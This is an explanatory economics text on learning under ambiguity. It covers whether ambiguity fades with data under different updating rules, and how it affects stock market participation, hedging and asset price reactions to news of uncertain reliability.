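The economist Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that repeated draws with replacement from one Ellsberg urn resolve ambiguity in the long run. For example, a coin may land heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and a person's priors may give the 60% coin a weight anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If she updates all of these priors and 60% of the tosses land heads, every posterior weight on the 60% coin approaches 1 as the tosses accumulate.

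| Tosses | Weight on the 60% coin | Chance of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10–0.90 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 10 | 0.20–0.95 | 0.44–0.59 |
| 50 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.57–0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For any prior, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr(data | 60% coin) / Pr(data | 40% coin).

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the same for every prior. After 60 heads in 100 tosses it is about 3,300, large enough that starting odds of one to nine and nine to one both lead to near certainty. A maximum likelihood updater keeps only the prior that began at 0.9, so she becomes nearly certain sooner, but she reaches the same conclusion.

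The condition is that every prior gives the truth at least some fixed minimum weight. Positive weight alone is not enough. If her set includes priors with weights arbitrarily close to zero on the true 60% coin, each prior will eventually settle on that coin, but at any moment some will have hardly moved, so the bottom of her range stays at 0.4. A likelihood-ratio updater avoids this because she discards the priors that gave the true coin too little weight.

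Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that ambiguity can fade even if the person never learns the truth. This happens if the evidence comes to favour models that all make the same predictions. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, both of her models are wrong, but the 60% model fits better, so all her priors converge on it. She then no longer faces ambiguity, though her estimate is slightly too high. If the coin is fair, the condition fails because the two models fit equally well in the long run but make different predictions. Her range of weights returns to 0.1 to 0.9 whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens infinitely often with a fair coin.

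In the smooth ambiguity model, the effect of ambiguity also disappears as data accumulate. When φ is exponential, *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that a person's ambiguity attitude no longer affects her valuations once she has learned which model is true. Strong ambiguity aversion only delays this. The person with φ(x) = −1/x^50 and equal starting weights on the two coins values a bet on heads at 0.47 after 100 tosses with 60% heads, and at 0.60 after 300.

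### Ambiguity that survives in a single urn

Ambiguity does not vanish in every model of learning from one urn. Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, built a model in which it persists, to account for a report by Nicholls and colleagues that violations of Savage's sure-thing principle do not vanish. Their decision maker also drops priors that fit the data badly. But while Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test limits how far a theory may fall behind the best one over the whole sample, Zimper and Ma's test, in the long run, limits how far a prior may fall behind on average per observation. A slightly wrong prior can therefore pass however large the sample grows.

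Suppose each prior is certain of one bias for the coin, every bias from 0 to 1 is represented, and 60% of tosses land heads. With α = 0.1, the likelihood-ratio test keeps biases from about 0.57 to 0.63 after 1,000 tosses and from 0.597 to 0.603 after 100,000. If the person instead tolerates an average log-likelihood up to 0.02 per toss below the maximum, she keeps biases from about 0.50 to 0.69 after either sample or any longer one. Zimper and Ma describe the tolerance as a measure of stubbornness, which seems apt because after 100,000 tosses the evidence no longer supports a bias of 0.50.

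In an earlier paper, *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (2011), Zimper found that ambiguity can even grow as the sample gets larger. In the model, people partly trust one probability distribution and give the remaining weight to the best or worst possible outcome. Their ambiguity increases under full Bayesian updating and under two rules that Zimper calls optimistic and pessimistic.

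Suppose, as a simplified case, that a person is 99% confident that a coin is fair and thinks there is a 1% chance that a process she knows nothing about determines the tosses. Before any tosses, she puts the chance of heads between 0.495 and 0.505. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024, whereas the unknown process might have been certain to produce exactly that sequence. After ten tosses, whatever the results, her confidence that the coin is fair may be as low as 0.99/1,024 divided by (0.99/1,024 + 0.01), or about 9%, and her range for the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.04 to 0.96. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same range, because it keeps only the priors under which the unknown process was certain to produce the observed sequence.

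The problem is that, for every possible sample, the set of priors includes one made to fit it. Zimper did find one updating rule, due to Sarin and Wakker, under which people in the model learn the truth, but they stop showing any attitude to ambiguity after a single update.

### When the urn may change

In Epstein and Schneider's urn game, one coin ball keeps its colour and a new administrator chooses the other four balls each period. This game can be compared with one in which a single urn of the same kind serves for every draw. Before any draw, the two games look identical. After one black draw, a person who keeps every theory values a bet on another black at 0.33 with the single urn and at 0.31 with changing urns, since the next administrator may include fewer black balls than the last. If 60% of a very long run of draws are black, a person with any positive likelihood-ratio threshold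 α values the bet at 0.60 with the single urn and at 0.40 with changing urns.

The last figure follows from a theorem in *Learning Under Ambiguity*. Epstein and Schneider assume that the frequency of each outcome converges, and that one value of the fixed parameter explains those frequencies better than any other when each draw gets its most favourable likelihood. They also assume that at least one prior gives that value some weight, and that every prior that does so gives it at least a fixed minimum. Then, for any positive threshold α, all the person's surviving beliefs about the parameter converge on that value. Her range of probabilities for the next draw converges to the full range of likelihoods that go with that value, rather than to a single probability.

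In the urns, a black draw has a probability of at most 4/5 if the coin ball is black and 3/5 if it is white, and for a white draw these figures are reversed. Each black draw therefore multiplies the best-case odds of a black coin ball by 4/3, and each white draw multiplies them by 3/4. If more than half of the draws are black, she becomes sure that the coin ball is black. One, two or three of the other four balls may still be black, so her range for the next draw is 0.4 to 0.8, whether 55% or 75% of the draws have been black. A positive threshold affects only how quickly she reaches this range. With a threshold of zero, she never settles the colour of the coin ball if the share of black draws stays between about 29% and 71%.

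She may settle on a false parameter value. Suppose the coin ball is white, three administrators out of four put in three black balls, and the rest put in two. The chance of black then averages 0.55. After 500 draws with 275 black, a maximum likelihood updater puts the odds in favour of a black coin ball at (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million to one. If the next administrator puts in only one black ball, the chance of black is 0.2, well below her range. The empirical distribution method would keep both colours, and so the whole initial range of 0.2 to 0.8.

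Epstein and Schneider's theorem therefore describes what the person comes to believe. That belief is correct if the factors she cannot learn about are not skewed too far in one direction. In these urns, frequencies above 0.6 or below 0.4 identify the colour whatever the administrators did.

The remaining ambiguity differs from the uncertainty in models with hidden growth regimes, where people know the probabilities with which the economy switches. The person in Epstein and Schneider's model knows no such probabilities for the administrators' choices. She also cannot infer from a stable frequency that the urns are identical, because many processes with changing chances cannot be told apart from a constant one in any finite sample.

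### Signals of unknown precision

Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study a person for whom ambiguity about the parameter itself never disappears. She wants to estimate a number θ, such as the dividend a firm will pay, from a long series of signals. Each signal equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The error's standard deviation may differ from one signal to the next, and she knows only the range it lies in. She has a single prior over θ and updates it under every possible sequence of standard deviations.

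For any one sequence, Bayes' rule weights each signal by its precision. Once there are many signals, the prior hardly matters and the estimate is

(w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n), with w_i = 1/σ_i²,

where x_i is the i-th signal and σ_i its supposed standard deviation. As signals accumulate, each posterior narrows onto its own weighted average. But the averages differ, because she may suppose that the high signals happened to be the precise ones, or that the low signals were.

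Suppose the true θ is 0, every signal really has a standard deviation of 1, and she thinks each standard deviation lies between 1 and 2. The weights then run from 1/4 to 1. If she gives full weight to every positive signal and a quarter of the weight to every negative one, her estimate is 0.48, since the positive signals average 0.80 and the negative ones −0.80. She can push the estimate higher. A signal of 0.3 is positive but below 0.48, so giving it full weight drags the average down. The highest estimate, m, comes from treating signals above m as precise and those below m as imprecise. In the long run it solves

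E[max(x − m, 0)] = ¼ · E[max(m − x, 0)],

which gives m = 0.55. About 29% of the signals then count as precise. Favouring the low signals in the same way gives −0.55, and less extreme sequences give everything in between.

Even with unlimited signals, she is left with a set of beliefs, each certain of a different value, one for every value from −0.55 to 0.55. The interval's width depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest standard deviation. The table shows the limits for other ranges of standard deviations, with the true standard deviation still 1, next to the number of signals whose ordinary average would have a standard error of that size.

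| Range of standard deviations she allows | Long-run interval for θ | Signals giving a standard error as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | −0.08 to 0.08 | about 170 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.32 to 0.32 | about 10 |
| 1 to 2 | −0.55 to 0.55 | about 3 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.86 to 0.86 | about 1 |

The interval also widens as the true noise increases. If she allows standard deviations from 1 to 2 and the true one is 2, the limits are ±1.10.

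Reshidi and colleagues conclude that a person who judges estimates by their worst case generally ends up with a wrong one, and that a little ambiguity can cause a large error. In the case worked here, the middle of the interval happens to be the truth, so she would be right if she minimised her largest possible squared error. But suppose that each unit of overestimate costs her three times as much as a unit of underestimate. The estimate with the smallest worst-case cost is then a quarter of the way up the interval, at −0.27, and no further data will move it. They also show that an econometrician who learns by observing other people's actions may react too much or too little to information. (Learning from actions can also fail because people start to act alike whatever they know, which is the subject of Chen's *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, published in 2026.)

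Unknown precision can mislead people even if they are not cautious. In 2022 Chen modelled people who interpret ambiguous signals in whatever way best supports their bias. In the Gaussian example, two people who see the same signals could disagree for ever, one certain that θ is 0.55 because she wants it to be high and the other certain that it is −0.55 because he wants it to be low.

### Why the average of the signals is enough

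The interval exists only because the person still considers theories that require a coincidence, which becomes less likely with every signal. In a typical sample of 100 signals, the estimate of 0.55 comes from the theory that the 29 or so highest signals were the precise ones. The data are about six billion times less likely under that theory than under the truth. A likelihood-ratio updater with a threshold of 0.1 would typically discard it within about ten signals. A maximum likelihood updater would also converge to θ = 0, because normal errors are symmetric and the best-fitting theory is centred on the truth. This reverses the outcome in the film example, where maximum likelihood went wrong. Here the full Bayesian's set always contains the truth, along with every other value in the interval.

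It also matters that precision may vary across signals. If she knew that all the signals had the same standard deviation, they would get equal weights whatever its value, and every posterior would converge on the simple average. Iijima describes maximum likelihood, with the source wrongly treated as fixed, as the most efficient rule when the source can change, and that rule would also use the simple average.

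Cheng applies the empirical distribution method to the same model and arrives at that average directly. The person keeps every value of θ within a small distance ε of the sample mean. Since the standard deviations are bounded, the sample mean converges to the true θ whatever the sequence of precisions. She can therefore learn θ as exactly as she wants by choosing a small enough ε, without finding out which signals were precise. With standard deviations of at most 2, the standard error after 10,000 signals is at most 0.02.

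In the 2022 version of the paper, Cheng concludes that if traders use the average, doubts about the quality of news will eventually stop affecting an asset's price as reports about the same dividend accumulate. Under full Bayesian updating, the effect would persist.

This result depends on all the signals having the same mean. Suppose each report may be biased up or down by as much as 0.1, for reasons that vary from report to report. The sample mean then converges to θ plus the average bias, and she can only place θ within 0.1 of it, however many reports she reads. This case may be more realistic for analysts' forecasts or company announcements, whose writers often have an interest in how readers respond. Cheng accepts that ambiguity can persist here under the empirical distribution method as well. Its extent is easy to work out under that method, whereas the long-run result of full Bayesian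 updating when the means are also ambiguous is, as far as Cheng knows, an open question.

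## Portfolio choice: when investors enter, leave and hedge

Many households own no stocks, even though stocks have earned far more than safe assets over long periods. Risk alone does not explain this, because anyone who is sure that stocks earn more on average should buy at least a few. The risk of a very small holding is negligible next to its expected gain. In 1992 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed that ambiguity can keep an investor out of the market.

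### Prices at which an investor does not trade

Suppose that a share will be worth either $120 or $80 next year and that the safe interest rate is zero. An investor thinks the chance of $120 is between 0.4 and 0.6, so its expected value is between $96 and $104. Her worst case when buying is $96, so she buys only below that price. Her worst case when selling short (borrowing a share, selling it now and buying it back later) is $104, so she sells short only above that price. At any price in between, she wants no shares and sells any she already owns.

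An investor who is sure that the chance is 0.5 wants no shares only when the price is exactly $100. If she is risk averse, she trades less at other prices, but she still trades. Dow and Werlang proved that an ambiguity-averse investor can want no shares over a range of prices, using a model where the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do. Under maxmin, the investor holds no stock whenever her range of expected returns includes the safe rate. A smooth ambiguity investor has no such range of prices. When she holds no stock, every process gives her the same expected utility, so she judges the first share with her plain Bayesian weights.

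News can change both ends of the range. If good reports raise the lowest chance from 0.4 to 0.5, the investor buys at any price below $100 rather than only below $96. If a confusing report widens the range to 0.3–0.7, she stays out at every price from $92 to $108. When she enters or leaves depends on which probabilities she considers possible after the news.

### An investor who learns the average return

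*Learning Under Ambiguity* applies the likelihood-ratio test to an investor who is unsure of the equity premium, the amount by which stocks outperform the safe asset on average. A month has k trading dates. On each date the log return on stocks is either +σ/√k or −σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, and the chance of a rise is

1/2 + (θ + λ_t) / (2σ√k).

The average monthly log return is then θ + λ_t. Like the coin ball in the urns, θ never changes, so the investor can learn it. The term λ_t stands for influences she does not understand. It can take any value between −λ̄ and λ̄ and may change on every date, like the balls that each new administrator chooses. Each of her priors puts all its probability on one value of θ, and together they cover a wide range.

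After t months with an average log return of r̄, she tests every value of θ. When there are many trading dates a month, the log-likelihood of θ falls short of the maximum by t(θ − r̄)²/(2σ²). She keeps θ if this shortfall is at most −log α, where α is her threshold, so she keeps every value within σb/√t of r̄, with b = √(−2 log α). To predict the next return she adds the influences she cannot learn about, and her range of average returns becomes

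r̄ ± (λ̄ + σb/√t).

The part that depends on α shrinks as the sample grows, and the part that depends on λ̄ stays the same.

The investor wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth at a future date, and she can change her portfolio on every trading date. Her value at any time is log W + h(φ), where W is her wealth and φ is the share of past dates on which stocks rose, which sums up everything she has learned. Working backwards from the final date, she solves

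h(φ) = max over ω of min over p of E_p[ log(R_f + ω(R − R_f)) + h′(φ′) ].

Here ω is the share of wealth in stocks, R and R_f are the returns on stocks and the safe asset, and p ranges over the probabilities of a rise that she considers possible. The last term is the value of what she will know on the next date, when the share of rises will be φ′.

If she looks only one trading date ahead, the last term drops out and the solution is simple. Let e = r̄ + σ²/2 − r_f be her estimate of the equity premium, where r_f is the safe rate, and let m = λ̄ + σb/√t be the margin.

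| Estimate of the premium | Share of wealth in stocks |
|---|---|
| Above m | (e − m)/σ² |
| Between −m and m | 0 |
| Below −m | (e + m)/σ², a short position |

With α = 1 and λ̄ = 0, the margin is zero and the investor holds e/σ², as would a Bayesian with logarithmic utility and a flat prior. This Bayesian ignores how many observations the estimate is based on. If her estimate after a single month were 1%, she would borrow to put more than three times her wealth into stocks.

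### Stock holdings from 1960 to 2004

Epstein and Schneider gave this investor the monthly returns on US stocks from 1926 to 2004, after inflation. Volatility over that period was 19% a year, and they set the safe rate at 2%. They set α at 0.15 or 0.08, which correspond to tests at the 5% and 2.5% levels, and λ̄ at zero or 0.1% a month. The higher λ̄ leaves the premium uncertain by 1.2 percentage points a year in each direction, however much data arrives.

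The Bayesian investor's holding averaged 176% of her wealth and had no upward trend. It was higher in the 1960s than at the peak of the 1990s boom. The ambiguity-averse investor with α = 0.15 and λ̄ = 0 held 5.8% in December 1976 and 59.3% in December 2004. By her formula, 25 points of that increase came from the rise in her estimate of the premium from about 5.4% to 6.3% a year, and the other 28 came from the fall in her margin as the sample grew from 51 to 79 years.

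A more risk-averse Bayesian holds a sensible amount of stock, but her holding increases only slightly as data accumulate. With a relative risk aversion of 5, a horizon of 30 years and an estimated premium that is always 6%, she holds about 20% of her wealth in stock after 35 years of data and 25% after 79. The ambiguity-averse investor with α = 0.15 raises her holding from zero to about 50% over the same period.

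Epstein and Schneider calculated the prior a Bayesian would need to match the ambiguity-averse investor's holdings in both 1976 and 2004. It is centred on −6.4% a year, so the Bayesian would have been nearly certain in 1926 that stocks would do worse than the safe asset. But this Bayesian would have sold stocks short in every year before 1963, while the ambiguity-averse investor had more than 20% of her wealth in stocks in the early 1960s.

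The comparison depends on when the investor starts learning. Here she starts in 1926, when the data begin, but an investor in 1976 might have known about earlier returns or distrusted those from before the war. Either would change her margin and much of the trend.

### How the threshold governs entry

The updating rule enters this model only through α. The table applies the same formula to other thresholds, with λ̄ = 0 and the two premium estimates just given.

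| Threshold α | Share in stocks, December 1976 | Share in stocks, December 2004 | Years of data needed to enter if the estimate stays at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 149% | 175% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 105% | 14 |
| 0.15 | 6% | 59% | 38 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 30% | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 92 |

Each halving of α delays entry by about 14 years. As α approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

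A full Bayesian with the same priors never enters, because priors that each put all their weight on one value do not change. If her priors are instead bell-shaped, with means from −10% to 10% a year and a standard deviation of 5 points each, every prior moves most of the way towards the evidence after 51 years of data, and she holds 55% in stocks. After 79 years she holds 105%. If the estimate stayed at 6%, she would enter after 24 years, sooner than the likelihood-ratio investor with α = 0.15. The gap between her priors eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, faster than the 1/√t of the likelihood-ratio test. Whether an investor who updates prior by prior buys stocks therefore also depends on the priors she starts with.

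When λ̄ is positive, the choice of rule also matters in the long run. In the theories that fit best, every rise comes from the most favourable influence and every fall from the least favourable one. These influences cancel out and leave θ at r̄, so the investor's long-run range for the next return is r̄ ± λ̄. Cheng's empirical distribution method keeps every θ that could have produced the average, including those that needed consistently good or bad influences. This gives a range of r̄ ± λ̄ for θ and r̄ ± 2λ̄ for the next return. With λ̄ at 1.2% a year, Epstein and Schneider's investor eventually buys stocks if she estimates the premium at more than 1.2%, while an investor using Cheng's method needs an estimate above 2.4%. In December 2004, Epstein and Schneider's investor would have held 26% in stocks with α = 0.15, while one using Cheng's augmented i.i.d. test at the 95% level would still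 have been just outside the market.

### Leaving after losses

While she holds stocks, the ambiguity-averse investor adjusts her holding to a change in the estimated premium exactly as the Bayesian does, by 1/σ² times the change. Unlike the Bayesian, she may sell all her stocks after a loss. Suppose that in the year after December 1976 stocks had done 30 percentage points worse than the safe asset. Her estimate of the premium would have fallen from 5.4% to 4.7%, below her margin of 5.1%, and she would have sold everything. The Bayesian would have cut her holding from 149% to 131%. If stocks had then beaten the safe asset by 8 percentage points a year, the ambiguity-averse investor would have returned after about four years.

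Less confident investors stay out of the stock market more often. With α = 0.08, or with α = 0.15 and λ̄ at 0.1% a month, Epstein and Schneider's investors hold no stocks for long periods between 1960 and 2004. Lowering α matters most early on, and the effect fades as data accumulate, while raising λ̄ lowers the stock holding by the same 33 points in every year the investor is in the market.

### Contrarian holdings as a hedge

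An investor with a long horizon also cares about what she will learn. If she is a Bayesian with logarithmic utility, the value of her future knowledge does not affect her best portfolio today. Under ambiguity it does, because the worst-case probability depends on both that value and her portfolio.

The investor with α = 0.15 expects to profit only if the premium turns out to be clearly positive, so that she can buy, or clearly negative, so that she can sell short. The worst thing she can learn is that it is near zero. Suppose she has five years of data that give an estimated premium of −15% a year, with a range from about −32% to 1.5%. If she looks only one date ahead, she holds no stocks. If she plans ten years ahead and holds no stocks, her worst case is a run of high returns, which would move her estimate towards zero and leave her without a profitable trade. She therefore judges her position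 by the top of the range, where the premium is 1.5% and stocks are worth buying. A long position is a hedge because it makes money when high returns worsen her prospects. She puts almost 30% of her wealth into stocks and no more, because with a larger holding her worst case would again be low returns. The Bayesian with the same estimate would sell short stocks worth more than four times her wealth.

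A long-horizon investor also hedges by selling short when the estimate is positive but inside the margin. Epstein and Schneider find that these contrarian positions are large for an investor with five years of data and small for one with 35 years. If the estimate is outside the margin, the long-horizon investor holds the same position as one who looks only one date ahead.

The hedge protects against changes in the investor's range, so it depends on the updating rule. The full Bayesian who never enters has a fixed range and so has nothing to hedge, whatever her horizon. The result is less convincing as a description of households. In the model, planning further ahead does bring people into the market, but some of them enter by shorting stocks that they estimate to be a good investment, which few people who avoid the stock market do.

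### A purchase at 0.54

A single trade shows what each rule can cost an investor. In Walley's model, as Cheng analyses it, an event has happened in 60% of a very long run of periods, and an asset that pays 1 if it happens next time costs 0.54.

The maximum likelihood investor puts the chance between 0.56 and 0.66, so she expects to gain at least 0.02 and buys. The empirical distribution investor, with a range of 0.50 to 0.70, and the full Bayesian, with a range of 0 to 1, stay out. If the chance is in fact 0.5, the maximum likelihood investor loses 0.04 on average. She would also have stayed out without the data.

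An investor whose range still includes the truth avoids such losses, on short sales as well as purchases, but she misses good trades. If ψ is steady and the chance is 0.6, the maximum likelihood investor earns 0.06 on average and the other two earn nothing. Someone who thought the chance was either 0.5 or 0.6 would do well to buy unless she gave 0.5 a probability above 60%, but an investor who could assign that probability would not need any of these rules.

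The rules lead to different trades only at some prices. Below 0.50, the investor who uses the empirical distribution buys as well, and between 0.56 and 0.66, nobody trades. The full Bayesian does not trade at any price between 0 and 1.

### Saving over a lifetime

Many people own no stocks, and those who do hold a roughly constant share of their savings in stocks at every age. Standard life-cycle models without ambiguity predict that this share falls with age, especially early in adult life. In these models, a young worker's future wages resemble a large safe asset, so she can put most of her small savings into stocks, and she should reduce that share as she has fewer working years left. The models also predict that richer people hold a smaller share in stocks, but in the data they hold a larger one.

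In *Learning, Ambiguity, and Life-Cycle Portfolio Allocation* (2011), Claudio Campanale added ambiguity about stock returns to a life-cycle model. As in Epstein and Schneider, part of the ambiguity disappears as people observe returns. Campanale set the parameters to match the average participation rate and the average stock share among participants. The model then also produced a stock share that is roughly constant across ages, and went some way towards one that rises with wealth. The flat age profile is evidence for the model because, unlike the averages, it was not a target. The young have more reason to hold stocks because of their future wages, but less confidence that stocks will pay, and these two effects may offset each other.

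One difficulty for this kind of explanation is that people can learn too slowly. Suppose someone learns only from the returns she sees after the age of 20 and always estimates the premium at 6%. Under Epstein and Schneider's formula with α = 0.15, she would buy her first shares at about 58. Many people would invest in their thirties only if they used a higher threshold, started with a narrower set of priors or learned from returns before their own time. Kim Peijnenburg's *Life-Cycle Asset Allocation with Ambiguity Aversion and Learning* (2018) also combines ambiguity with learning over a lifetime.

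### Continuous time

Other models let the investor trade at every instant, using a continuous-time version of the recursion that Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein published in 2002. At each moment the investor has a range of possible average returns and judges her plan by the worst of them. As in the discrete version, her set of priors over whole histories is rectangular and she updates it prior by prior, so she keeps to her plans. Jianjun Miao's *Ambiguity, Risk and Portfolio Choice under Incomplete Information* (2009) applies this approach to an investor who cannot observe the average return directly.

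The recursion does not determine how the range should respond to data. Most applications leave out learning and keep the width of the range constant, as if the investor had already learned everything she could. In a dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, Choi asks when that assumption is justified, when ambiguity disappears and what determines how much remains. Choi treats a learning mechanism as a map from each history to a set of probabilities for the next step, and applies it to portfolio choice and asset prices. For Epstein and Schneider's investor, the margin is λ̄ after a long enough sample, so a range of constant width describes the end of her learning. With λ̄ at 1.2% a year and α at 0.15, however, the part of the margin that she could still learn away was more than three times as large as λ̄ after 79 years of data, so constant width would have been a poor assumption for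 an investor like her even in 2004.

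## Asset prices: how markets react to news of unknown quality

A share price settles where somebody is willing to hold the share, so it reflects how cautiously holders read the news. Much of that news is hard to judge. For example, a trader who hears that a drug trial is going well may have no idea how far to trust the report. In *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing*, Epstein and Schneider (2008) found that when traders update prior by prior, bad news moves prices more than good news, and traders want a discount before any news arrives. Neither result holds under maximum likelihood updating.

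### One report about one dividend

A firm will pay a dividend of m + u, where u is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the firm pays, traders see a report

s = u + e,

where the error e is also normal with mean 0 and does not depend on u. Its variance v measures how unreliable the report is, and traders know only that v lies between 0.5 and 3. They expect s to be zero, so s is the surprise in the news. For any one value of v, Bayes' rule puts the expected dividend at

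m + γs, with γ = 1/(1 + v).

The weight γ is 0.67 for the most reliable report that traders consider possible and 0.25 for the least reliable. A trader who uses full Bayesian updating keeps the whole range of weights between these two values.

To find the price, Epstein and Schneider assume that all traders are alike, hold the shares between them and do not mind risk. The safe interest rate is zero. The price is then the lowest expected dividend:

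- m + 0.25s if s is positive;
- m + 0.67s if s is negative.

The price reflects the worst case for someone who owns the share, which is that good news is mostly noise and bad news is accurate. A surprise of +1 therefore raises the price by 0.25, while a surprise of −1 lowers it by 0.67. Surprises of +2 and −2 raise it by 0.5 and lower it by 1.33. If traders knew that v was 1, the price would move by half the surprise in either direction.

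Prices in this market fall further than they rise, although the dividend and the errors are both symmetrically distributed. The price change on the day of the report has a skewness (a standard measure of lopsidedness, zero for a symmetric distribution) of about −1, whatever the true variance. Daily stock returns also tend to be negatively skewed. Epstein and Schneider add that the skew is stronger in large firms, fashionable stocks and stocks that have recently risen, the ones most in the news. Other economists attribute the skew to bad news arriving in clusters, and both explanations can be true.

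In the model, prices can also be more volatile than the news justifies, but only if reports are poor. If v is really 3, the price change has a standard deviation of 0.95, against 0.50 if traders know v. If v is really 1, ambiguity makes the price slightly less volatile, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.71.

### The discount before the news

Now go back to the moment before the report. The average dividend is m, and nobody doubts it. Yet the price after the report will on average be below m, because bad surprises cost more than good ones bring. The shortfall is the gap between the two weights times the average size of a bad surprise, counting good surprises as zero:

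(0.67 − 0.25) × √(1 + v) / √(2π).

The discount is largest when v is 3, so traders assume that value and pay 0.33 less than m. If v is actually 1, a buyer earns the 0.33 back, gaining on average about 0.10 when the report arrives and 0.24 when the firm pays.

A Bayesian investor would not demand extra compensation for poor-quality future reports. The quality of reports affects when she learns about the dividend but not the total risk she bears, so it doesn't change today's price. In Epstein and Schneider's model, it can change the price. A share can fall when a merger is announced just because traders expect months of reports that they won't know how to interpret. Epstein and Schneider therefore warn that such a fall doesn't necessarily mean the market thinks the merger is a bad idea, which is the usual interpretation.

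Diversification does not remove the discount either. Suppose a trader owns a thousand small firms, each with its own independent report. The risks nearly cancel, so a Bayesian with a little of each firm wants no premium for them. The ambiguity-averse trader still treats the good reports, about half of the total, as noise and the bad ones as accurate, so the average discount is the same as for one firm. The discount is smaller when there is less to learn about the dividend. If the dividend's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, with the same reports, the discount would be only 0.01.

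Some studies find that shares with more firm-specific risk earn more, and the usual explanation is that many households hold too few stocks. Epstein and Schneider object that one well-diversified fund would bid this premium away. The premium in their own model is open to a similar objection. A fund that committed to ignoring the reports and holding every share until the firm paid out would value each share at m, as would a fund that assigned probabilities to the possible values of v. Either fund would buy at any price below m and shrink the discount, so the result holds only if most large investors are ambiguity averse and update prior by prior.

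### The same news under maximum likelihood

Epstein and Schneider do not try another updating rule, but maximum likelihood updating is easy to calculate in their setup. A trader who uses it adopts the single value of v that makes the observed surprise s most likely. Since s is normally distributed with variance 1 + v, that value is s² − 1, or the nearest end of the range if s² − 1 falls outside it. It is 0.5 when |s| is below 1.22 and 3 when |s| is 2 or more.

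| Surprise | Price change, v known to be 1 | Price change, full Bayesian | Price change, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1.50 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| +2 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| −2 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −0.50 |
| −3 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −0.75 |

The reaction is now symmetric, because the size of a surprise, not its sign, is evidence about v. The price also no longer has a discount before the news arrives. It starts at m, because gains and losses balance on average for every v.

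Under maximum likelihood, the price movement grows with the surprise until it reaches 0.82 at a surprise of 1.22, and then shrinks, so a firm that beats expectations by 2 gains less than a firm that beats them by 1. Some scepticism about startling reports makes sense. A Bayesian who gave equal weight to variances of 0.5 and 3 would also discount them, but her price would still move more for larger surprises, by 0.49, 0.85 and 1.00 for surprises of 1, 2 and 3. The maximum likelihood trader discounts them too much because she changes her mind about v completely after one report. Tang's conditional maximum likelihood rule also gives a symmetric reaction, since it depends only on the distance between the report and each possible dividend.

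Under a milder likelihood test with a threshold α of 0.15, a trader keeps every value of v unless the surprise is larger than about 3.4, so she prices ordinary news exactly as a full Bayesian does. Even at α = 0.5, she drops values of v only if the surprise exceeds 2.4. One report provides very little evidence about its own reliability, and only a rule as strict as maximum likelihood treats it as providing more.

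### Many reports

Suppose that more and more reports arrive about the same dividend, each with its own unknown variance between 0.5 and 3. However many arrive, a full Bayesian still worries that the unfavourable ones are the accurate ones, which is the long-run result of Reshidi and colleagues. If every variance is really 1, the price settles 0.71 below the dividend. If a very large number of reports were due to arrive together, traders would discount the price by 1.22 beforehand, nearly four times the discount for a single report.

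Cheng's empirical distribution method considers only dividends close to the average of the reports. If traders set the tolerance by a 95% confidence interval and assume the largest variance, they price the share at the average minus 3.4/√n, where n is the number of reports. This discount is the same after good and bad news, and it shrinks from 0.34 after a hundred reports to 0.03 after ten thousand. After one report it would be 3.4, far larger than traders' prior uncertainty about the dividend, so the method is not useful in the single-report case that Epstein and Schneider started from.

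The discount can also persist in the infinite-horizon version of Epstein and Schneider's model. Each report there concerns only the next dividend, and a new report arrives after the firm pays it, so traders can calculate how large past errors were. If they believed that the variance of these errors never changed, a long history would reveal it, and the asymmetric response to good and bad news would vanish under any sensible learning rule. But if the variance may change from report to report, knowing its past average leaves the next report as doubtful as the first, and the discount stays. Which case is more realistic depends on the kind of news. Epstein and Schneider expect traders to learn how well a published statistic predicts dividends, but think it almost impossible to measure the reliability of news stories.

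### The market after September 11, 2001

In the 2004 working version of the paper, Epstein and Schneider apply the model to the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US stock market fell sharply when it reopened on September 17, lost more over the following week, and was back at its pre-attack level by October 5. Dividend growth did not change in the end. Epstein and Schneider ask what traders could have been thinking in the meantime.

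In the model, traders fear that growth may drop permanently by half a percentage point a year. They receive twenty good or bad signals a day and believe each is right with a probability between 58% and 60.8%. To value shares, they treat good signals as 58% reliable and bad ones as 60.8% reliable. One good signal and one bad one would cancel out for a Bayesian, but for these traders the pair cuts the odds of unchanged growth by 11%. A day with ten of each cuts those odds by more than two-thirds. The upper limit cannot be much higher than 60.8%, because when 58% of signals are good, traders with a limit above 61% would become increasingly sure of a change that never happened.

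In the best-fitting Bayesian model, signals are right 56% of the time. The model requires that traders feared a serious drop in growth from the first day, and it predicts a quicker recovery than the one that followed. In the ambiguity model, traders start out thinking that probably nothing has changed. The observed prices are about 34 times more likely under this model than under the Bayesian one, and it has no more parameters to fit. This is respectable evidence, though it comes from 19 trading days of one episode, which was picked because growth turned out to be unharmed.

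Maximum likelihood updating, in which traders adopt the explanation that makes a signal most probable, would have pushed prices the other way. While traders think unchanged growth is the likelier state, a good signal is most probable if signals are reliable and a bad one if they are unreliable, so traders would believe good news and discount bad news. One good and one bad signal would together raise their odds of unchanged growth by about 12%, which makes it hard to explain a week of further losses with such traders.

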